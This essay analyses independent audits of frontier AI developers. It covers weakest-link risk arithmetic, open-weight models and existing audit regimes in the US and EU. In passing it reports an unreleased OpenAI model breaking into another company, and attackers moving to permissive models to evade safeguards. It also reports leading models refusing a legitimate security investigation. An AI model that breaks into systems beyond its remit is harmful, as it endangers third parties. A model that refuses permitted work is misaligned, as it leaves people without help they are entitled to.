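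Anthropic's explanation fits the race argument, but a company that wants more freedom has an obvious reason to offer it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that no developer has yet paused and been left behind in the way it describes. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The clause from 2024 had already made the earlier policy partly conditional, but the new version makes Anthropic's dependence on its competitors much more explicit.

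Gallagher recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. An auditor who tested the capabilities independently would make it harder for any company to give in to that pressure, and auditing its competitors as well would reduce the pressure.

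### Audits that check only the procedure

An audit might confirm that a company followed its written rules and still miss the corners it cut. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the rules don't require a particular test, skipping it isn't a violation, so there is no chance that this kind of review will penalise the company for it.

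Companies that expect an audit of their promises also have a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed voluntary policy. The SB 53 framework defines levels of risk but sets no binding safeguards for them. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against this framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

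Checking whether a company followed its own procedures can still be useful when the rules are clear. An auditor with authority to interpret xAI's 50% threshold could have ruled before the release on whether it covered coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous about which safeguards its new coding model needed. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the model was released.

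Anthropic's policy also provides for a deeper review, in which outsiders assess the reasoning in its risk reports and say where they disagree. METR's criticism of those reports shows that such a review can question a company's conclusions as well as its paperwork. This matters to rivals because they gain little assurance from learning that a competitor followed rules it wrote itself and could have made easy.

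### Firms that stay careful anyway

Some companies may keep their standards whatever their rivals do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to release and limits on employees' use of the model. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

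Amodei also expects Anthropic's example to influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

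If this works, a careless firm loses staff and customers even without an audit. In the earlier example, an audited firm skipped its test because an unaudited rival's lead raised the gain from skipping to 30, while the expected penalty was only 25. If skipping the test would also lose the firm staff and customers worth 10, the total expected loss would be 35, more than the gain, and the firm would run the test. Premise 4 therefore does not apply equally to every developer.

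But Anthropic's delay is limited evidence that a company will stay careful however much it stands to lose. A company near the lead may be able to absorb a six-week delay, and Johnson reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also pushes companies to lower their standards, and that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it is in the lead. He wants legislation that would require other developers to carry out testing and accept embedded evaluators too. If the rival's lead in the example raised the gain from skipping the test to 40, even the firm with 10 to lose in staff and customers would skip it.

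## The risk left by firms that stay outside

A hold-out can cause a disaster even if its example leads no other firm to cut corners. The fifth premise, that hold-outs account for a large share of the risk, therefore matters most to the public. Brundage and colleagues warn about the industry's "weakest links", a term with an exact meaning in economics that fits only some AI harms.

### Total effort and the weakest link

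Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways a shared benefit can depend on individual contributions. It may depend on their sum, on the smallest one (the weakest link) or on the largest one (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls the first case "total effort" and illustrates all three with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into its wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if the city has several walls, on the highest wall.

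Suppose a careful firm acting alone would put 9 units of effort into safety and a careless one would put in 1. If safety depends on the firms' total effort, the careful firm supplies all 9 units and the careless one free-rides. If safety depends on the weakest link, meaning the firm that makes the least effort, the careless firm supplies 1 unit and the careful firm also stops at 1, because any more would be wasted.

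Hirshleifer concluded that people usually fall less far short of the ideal level of protection when the weakest member sets the level for the group, since anyone who does less lowers everyone's protection, including their own. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed experimentally, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, that free-riding is lowest in weakest-link cases and highest in best-shot cases. Varian shows that there is no shortfall if the members are identical. If they differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a very careless member, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows.

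If AI safety worked entirely like this, auditing five careful firms would achieve nothing until the careless sixth joined. If only total effort mattered, each audit would help regardless of what the other firms did. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats these two cases as the ends of a range that includes "weaker-link" cases, where low contributions matter more than high ones but don't fully determine the outcome.

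### Which AI harms depend on one careless firm

Everyday accidents, such as bad medical advice, are close to the total-effort case because they tend to increase with the number of users. If all developers have the same error rate and one with 40% of the users halves its own, total harm falls by a fifth. Auditing the most popular products would cover most of this harm, even if many small firms stayed outside.

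Theft is closer to the weakest-link case. If six companies hold equally capable models, a thief only needs to break into the one with the worst security. But a poorly guarded model is a weak link only if it is good enough for the thief's purpose.

Deliberate misuse falls between the two. A well-informed attacker can look for the least protected model, while others will use whichever one they know. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify. One careless developer could be enough to cause enormous damage if its system escaped, but less capable systems might do only local harm.

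Some safety work is a best shot, meaning that the benefit depends on the most successful single effort and it matters little how many firms take part. If one developer's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the flaw is repaired, everyone who installs the update benefits. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

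### One careless firm among six

Suppose five firms each have a 4% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a careless sixth firm has a 15% chance. If the incidents are independent, the chance of a year without one is 0.96⁵ × 0.85, or 69.3%, so the chance of at least one is 30.7%.

| Firms audited | Yearly chance at each of the five | Yearly chance at the careless firm | Chance of at least one incident |
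|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 15% | 30.7% |
| The five | 1% | 15% | 19.2% |
| The careless firm only | 4% | 3% | 20.9% |
| All six | 1% | 3% | 7.8% |

Auditing the careless firm alone lowers the chance of an incident by 9.8 percentage points, almost as much as auditing all five other firms. An auditor with time for only one firm should therefore choose the careless one. If the other five have already been audited, auditing the careless firm lowers the chance by even more, 11.4 points. This is not a pure weakest-link case, because auditing the other five also lowers the risk when the careless firm is not audited.

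The result depends on the hold-out being careless. If it had the same 4% chance as the others, auditing the other five would cut the total from 21.7% to 8.7%, and auditing the sixth as well would lower it only to 5.9%. An unaudited firm may be careful. Z.ai delayed publishing its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part. This was not an independent audit, but it suggests that Z.ai was not indifferent to the risks.

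Incidents are independent if one at one firm doesn't change the chance of one at another. They may not be independent in practice, because developers may share software, testing methods or contractors. Freedman and Hadfield report that Anthropic's models reached outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. A contractor with several clients could make the same mistake at each of them.

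Suppose a flaw in shared software has a 3% chance each year of causing incidents at all six firms at once, while each firm's overall chance of an incident stays the same as before any audits. The chance of at least one incident in a year then falls from 30.7% to 19.3% because more of the incidents happen together, but a bad year could now involve six incidents instead of one.

An audit of a single firm might uncover the shared flaw, and if all six firms repaired it, the chance would fall to 16.8%. Wide participation matters less for a flaw like this, provided that auditors can warn the hold-outs and they act on the warning. But if all the auditors rely on the same inadequate test, all six audits may miss the flaw.

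### Measuring coverage by risk

Auditing the five ordinary firms but not the careless one covers 83% of firms. If the careless firm runs 10% of the most capable systems, the audits cover 90% of those systems. Without audits, the five firms together would be expected to have 20 incidents over 100 years and the careless firm 15, so if every incident does equal harm, the audits cover only 57% of the risk.

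Incidents may not do equal harm. If the careless firm's systems are weak and its incidents do a tenth as much damage as the others', coverage by risk rises to 93%. If its incidents do three times as much damage, coverage falls to 31%. Coverage measures the risk that audits reach, but audits remove only part of that risk. If all incidents do equal harm, the five audits reach 57% of the risk and eliminate 43% of the total.

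Nobody has reliable figures for these chances or for the harm an incident would do, and counting known incidents is a poor substitute. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records, whereas a company that never searched would seem to have had none. A regulator that ranked companies by known incidents might audit the most open company and not the most secretive one.

Comparisons between published and private models have a similar bias. Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public and find its faults without the developer's help, but they may never learn about a fault in a model that a company uses only internally. A longer list of known faults in published models is therefore not proof that they are more dangerous than private ones.

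### Whether misusers and customers go elsewhere

If audited firms strengthen their safeguards, some of the misusers they turn away may use an unaudited firm's model instead. The example also assumes that this doesn't happen, so that auditing five firms leaves the sixth firm's risk unchanged. If these misusers raised the sixth firm's chance of an incident from 15% to 20%, the total risk would be 23.9%, and about 60% of the benefit of the five audits would remain. The sixth firm's chance would have to reach 27% to cancel the whole benefit.

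Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found signs of displacement in one hacking campaign. The attacker had set up several American and Chinese models but relied on China's DeepSeek for automated attacks. Unit 42 thinks the American providers' controls probably pushed the attacker towards the most permissive model. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. None of the automated attacks fully succeeded.

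The attacker used DeepSeek through the company's online service, so DeepSeek had a chance to monitor the activity. An audit could have examined whether the company tried to do so. Unit 42 learned about the campaign only because the attacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its files.

Attackers have more privacy when they download a capable model and run it on their own computers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that attackers had held back from using the best models because the companies running them could observe their methods and targets.

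However, many serious misusers still use monitored models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies and criminal groups that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, even though the company monitors how the models are used. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved its most capable class of models. The report covers only the misusers Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many went elsewhere.

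OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If a strict developer blocks one stage of an attack, the attacker might therefore complete that stage with another company's model.

Legitimate customers may also leave if safeguards interfere with their work. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help. According to Lawfare, these models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. It switched because of the refusals, not because of an audit, but an auditor who looked only for harmful answers could encourage more refusals like these.

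Price is probably a stronger reason for most customers to switch. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An audit that costs a large developer 0.04% of its revenue would hardly affect such gaps.

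### Models that anyone can download

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it privately and modify it. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Even if the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, users can often undo that training easily.

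The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Both lags are well within the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues use to define frontier systems.

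The estimated lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. These studies used different tests and models, so the October figure does not show that the lag grew again.

Estimates of how far the followers lag depend heavily on the test. Z.ai's published results put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on one hacking benchmark, but Epoch AI placed it months behind on a combined index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the shorter estimates could understate the lag.

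An audit is most useful before the weights are published. The auditor can examine which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, whether it tested the model with the safeguards stripped out, and who has the authority to stop the release. If the auditor finds a serious fault a week after publication, the developer can correct the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

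An auditor could still examine much of the company afterwards, including the security of its unpublished models, its plans for the next release and its monitoring of its own online service. Outsiders can also test the published model without the company's permission. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. However, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

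Such tests can show what a model will do, but not what the company knew when it released the model or what it is building next. An audit of the developer also can't track how other people use private copies. For open-weight models, wide participation would reduce the risk mainly by changing decisions before release.

### Developers in China

Several of the leading open-weight models come from China, where Brundage and colleagues reported less outside assessment. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese organisation among them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were not on the list.

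Some researchers in China do examine the risks, even though there is less outside assessment. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported tests of whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its "yellow zone", an intermediate category of risk, and called for more detailed study. Testing by a research institute can reveal dangerous abilities, but it does not replace an audit with access to a company's internal records.

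Chinese developers also depend on American ones more than a count of firms suggests. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on huge numbers of answers extracted from American models. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of another model's abilities, and the agencies say it greatly shortens development. They represent one side of a technological rivalry, but if they are right, an audit that checks an American developer's defences against copying could also slow the unaudited developers that copy its models.

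### Whether auditing the leaders would be enough

Auditing only the few most capable developers would cost less and spare many small firms. It could still cover most of the danger if harm rises steeply with capability. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, which suggests that weaker models pose less of this kind of risk. In the six-firm example, audits covered 93% of the risk when the hold-out's incidents did only a tenth as much damage.

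Leaders' audits can also warn of dangers that followers' models may later pose. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If auditors discover that a leading model can exploit a new kind of software flaw, others may be able to fix the flaw before an unaudited developer publishes a model with the same ability. Followers could then stay outside the audit regime without exposing the public to an unforeseen danger.

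But the warning lasts only a few months. If the hold-out in the example catches up and its incidents become as damaging as the others', coverage by risk falls from 93% to 57%, even though no firm has joined or left. With a lag of three to seven months, this could happen before the leaders' next annual audit. Preparation also works better when people can fix the weakness quickly, as with a software update, than when no fix is ready.

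A model can be dangerous without being the most capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If a rule covered only the three most capable developers, a company always six months behind might never face an audit, however powerful its models became. A rule with a fixed capability threshold would cover that company once its models crossed it.

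Premise 5 is therefore strongest for misuse and theft once several developers have passed the same dangerous level, and weakest for new dangers that only the leaders' latest models pose. Even in that case, auditing only the leaders could let a less careful follower overtake them, as in the two-team race model.

Models used only inside a company make the leaders' audits more important. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, according to Freedman and Hadfield, so an audit limited to released products would have missed it. An audit of the whole company could cover such models, but public rankings can't reliably identify which companies have them. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the index's scores earlier with private models. A company with no public product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would not appear in the ranking, and a regulator might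 have to inspect it to find out whether it was a leader.

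## Who is covered by today's AI audit regimes

Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a European code calls for outside testing of the riskiest models. Each leaves out firms that another includes, and some capable developers are probably outside all three.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its text, which asks each company for four "layers":

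1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

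The third layer is narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company whose weak controls work as designed could therefore pass. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

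Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed Trump's AI accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it and circulated it before a White House lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was something "the whole industry could come to". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

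Amazon is outside the accord, which matters for coverage because its Ergo model was only about six months behind the best closed models in December. Safe Superintelligence, France's Mistral and all the Chinese developers are also outside it.

A company that refuses to sign the accord, or signs and does nothing, faces no penalty under it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord leaves room for later laws. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive claims, which could include a signatory falsely telling customers it had passed an audit.

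The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker, with The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoting the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

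These deadlines are in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before setting the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies must also announce by 31 December how they will monitor "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined those areas. Communication with the task force will now go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found and Amazon joined in 2024. The two companies may therefore help shape shared practice that they haven't promised to follow.

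Desai points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, so a firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. The text also accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a company could perhaps satisfy the third layer with an arrangement it already has. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. The accord may change little at Anthropic, which already had METR's evaluators inside the company, but it could change much more at a company that has had less outside scrutiny.

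### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier state laws generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The bill had support from both parties, with votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

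Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test counts affiliates, so it includes a small laboratory that belongs to a large group. It leaves out well-funded start-ups with few sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. A company that meets the computing test but not the revenue test must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

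A developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the law, however capable the models are. The amount of computing is a rough guide to danger, because a company can make a more capable model with the same amount by using better methods or training on another model's answers. Some of the followers that worry people most could therefore fall below the threshold. The law has no exemption for foreign companies, but Illinois would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff or property in the United States.

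The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to hire an auditor from about 1 April. By then, the model that first put the company over the computing threshold might be several generations old.

#### What the Illinois auditor checks

The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

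The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally as well as those it releases, which is an advantage over any audit limited to products. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on company premises and by restricting notes and copies.

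This access goes well beyond the limited internal information available at AAL-1. But the law does not require the auditor to rerun the company's safety tests, which is part of an AAL-2 audit, or to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company can comply more easily by promising less, just as Gallagher found with Anthropic's framework for California's SB 53.

Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Publication makes an Illinois audit more useful to rivals and customers than a report that only a board sees. Heavy redaction could undo much of that benefit, although the company must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can.

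The Illinois act also sets more detailed rules than the White House accord on who may audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a company that it buys other services from or sells them to.

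#### What a refusal would cost

Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for refusing an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both amounts are small compared with the illustrative $15 million cost of a large developer's audit.

A company that refuses to be audited for three years would avoid $45 million in audit costs and pay at most $7 million in penalties (1 + 3 + 3) if each year counts as one violation. If the missing report counts as a second violation each year, the maximum rises to $16 million, still much less than the audits would have cost. With the strict auditor in the earlier example, who cost $110 million a year including delay and legal risk, the company would avoid $330 million in costs.

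The fines alone would not persuade a company to comply. A public lawsuit could do much more damage, especially to a company that sells to governments or is about to go public. The companies least sensitive to bad publicity would have the most reason to refuse, and their audits may matter most.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly statement with the state before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state will publish a list of the companies that file, which should at least give the public a first count of those that accept they are large enough to require an audit.

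If the federal government adopts equivalent or stricter rules, including independent audits, Illinois can let companies comply with those instead.

### States that regulate the auditors

California and Virginia have focused first on auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two complementary California measures. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition is an advocacy group whose experts testified on the California measures and suggested wording for the Illinois law.

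Neither California measure requires developers to undergo an audit, but the two could help fill the gap in the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and an auditor who works there would presumably have to register. California's rules on auditors could then affect audits that companies undergo because of the accord or the Illinois law.

The working groups will have a hard job. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very difficult, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If the standards are vague, registration would show that an auditor had met the formal requirements but would be weak evidence that its conclusions deserve trust.

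Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of independent auditors and recommend legislation, but for now it doesn't cover any developers or license any auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Federal reviews and bills

The federal government also has a voluntary review. Under an executive order signed in June 2026, developers can submit certain frontier models to the government before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

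Congress may go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had previously supported state AI laws but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

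*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. OpenAI's support fits the argument for wide participation, since a company that already pays for outside scrutiny gains if its rivals must do the same. A national rule could also spare OpenAI from following several different state laws, so its support doesn't prove that it fears careless competitors.

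Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December, so they do not yet bind any developer.

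### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter, the one that matters for audits, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. It has no revenue test and does not exempt models whose weights are published.

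#### When the code requires outside evaluation

Companies that follow the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

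Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. The first avoids repeating an expensive test for a minor update, and the second prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But the company first decides for itself whether an exception applies. A developer that set demanding conditions on secrecy or pay could have trouble finding an evaluator and then rely on the second exception, unless European officials challenged it.

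The chapter also calls for independent evaluators to have free access to models after release to look for problems that earlier tests missed. Together these rules require more outside testing than the White House accord, but they focus on particular models and do not require a standing audit of the whole company.

#### Who signed it

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers were not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

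| Developer | White House accord, 2026 | EU safety chapter, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Signed, without the other chapters |
| Meta, Nvidia | Signed | Not signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Not signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Not signed | Not signed |

Only four of the developers in the table signed both arrangements. Meta's chief executive drafted one after his company had rejected the other, while Microsoft and Amazon signed only the one Meta rejected. A company's absence from one regime is weak evidence that it objects to outside scrutiny in general, since it may dislike particular terms or the politics surrounding the agreement.

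#### What companies outside the code must do

Refusing to sign the code brings no penalty, but the Act still applies. A company whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act does not require it to hire an outside evaluator to do this. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has said that such companies may get more requests for information.

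The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, restrict the model's sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 400 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. A company that avoids the code can still face an outside examination, but only if the Commission chooses to start one.

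The Act's largest gap for frontier developers is in its coverage of models that are never sold, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An unreleased model that breaks into another company during a test might therefore fall outside the Act, although the Illinois framework would have to address the same danger.

### What became of the 2023 promises

Companies made similar promises before the White House accord. In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protecting unreleased weights and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

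Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A low score in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so publicly. Companies have a reason to stay quiet about security, because a detailed account of their defences could help thieves. The study therefore shows only that, two years after the promise, the public could not tell whether 11 companies had protected their weights. An auditor with inside access could have found out without publishing the details.

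The variation between companies is more worrying for the 2026 accord. All 16 made the same kind of promise, with no penalty for breaking it, but their visible results ranged from good to very poor, which a count of signatories would not have shown.

Differences in outside scrutiny seem to have followed a similar pattern. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers and placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai. The gaps were especially large in risk assessment and information sharing. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades depend partly on what companies choose to disclose, so they measure openness better than safety. The result still agrees with what Brundage and colleagues reported about outside assessment at that time.

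Two of the five lower-ranked companies, Meta and xAI, have since signed the White House accord. If they hire capable auditors and give them real access, the accord will widen participation among American developers. The other three companies are Chinese and remain outside it.

### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

A legal duty does not guarantee that audits take place. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

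For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers about six months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Those numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The share of covered employers that published the audit would be about 5% if all 391 used such tools, and 100% if only the 18 that published one did. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

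The law's definition of an auditor also caused problems. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, and that it left auditors, software sellers and employers to settle both questions in practice. The White House accord also leaves open what makes an auditor independent.

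In a later audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the first two years of enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints, although applicants often have no way to know that an employer used a tool on them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

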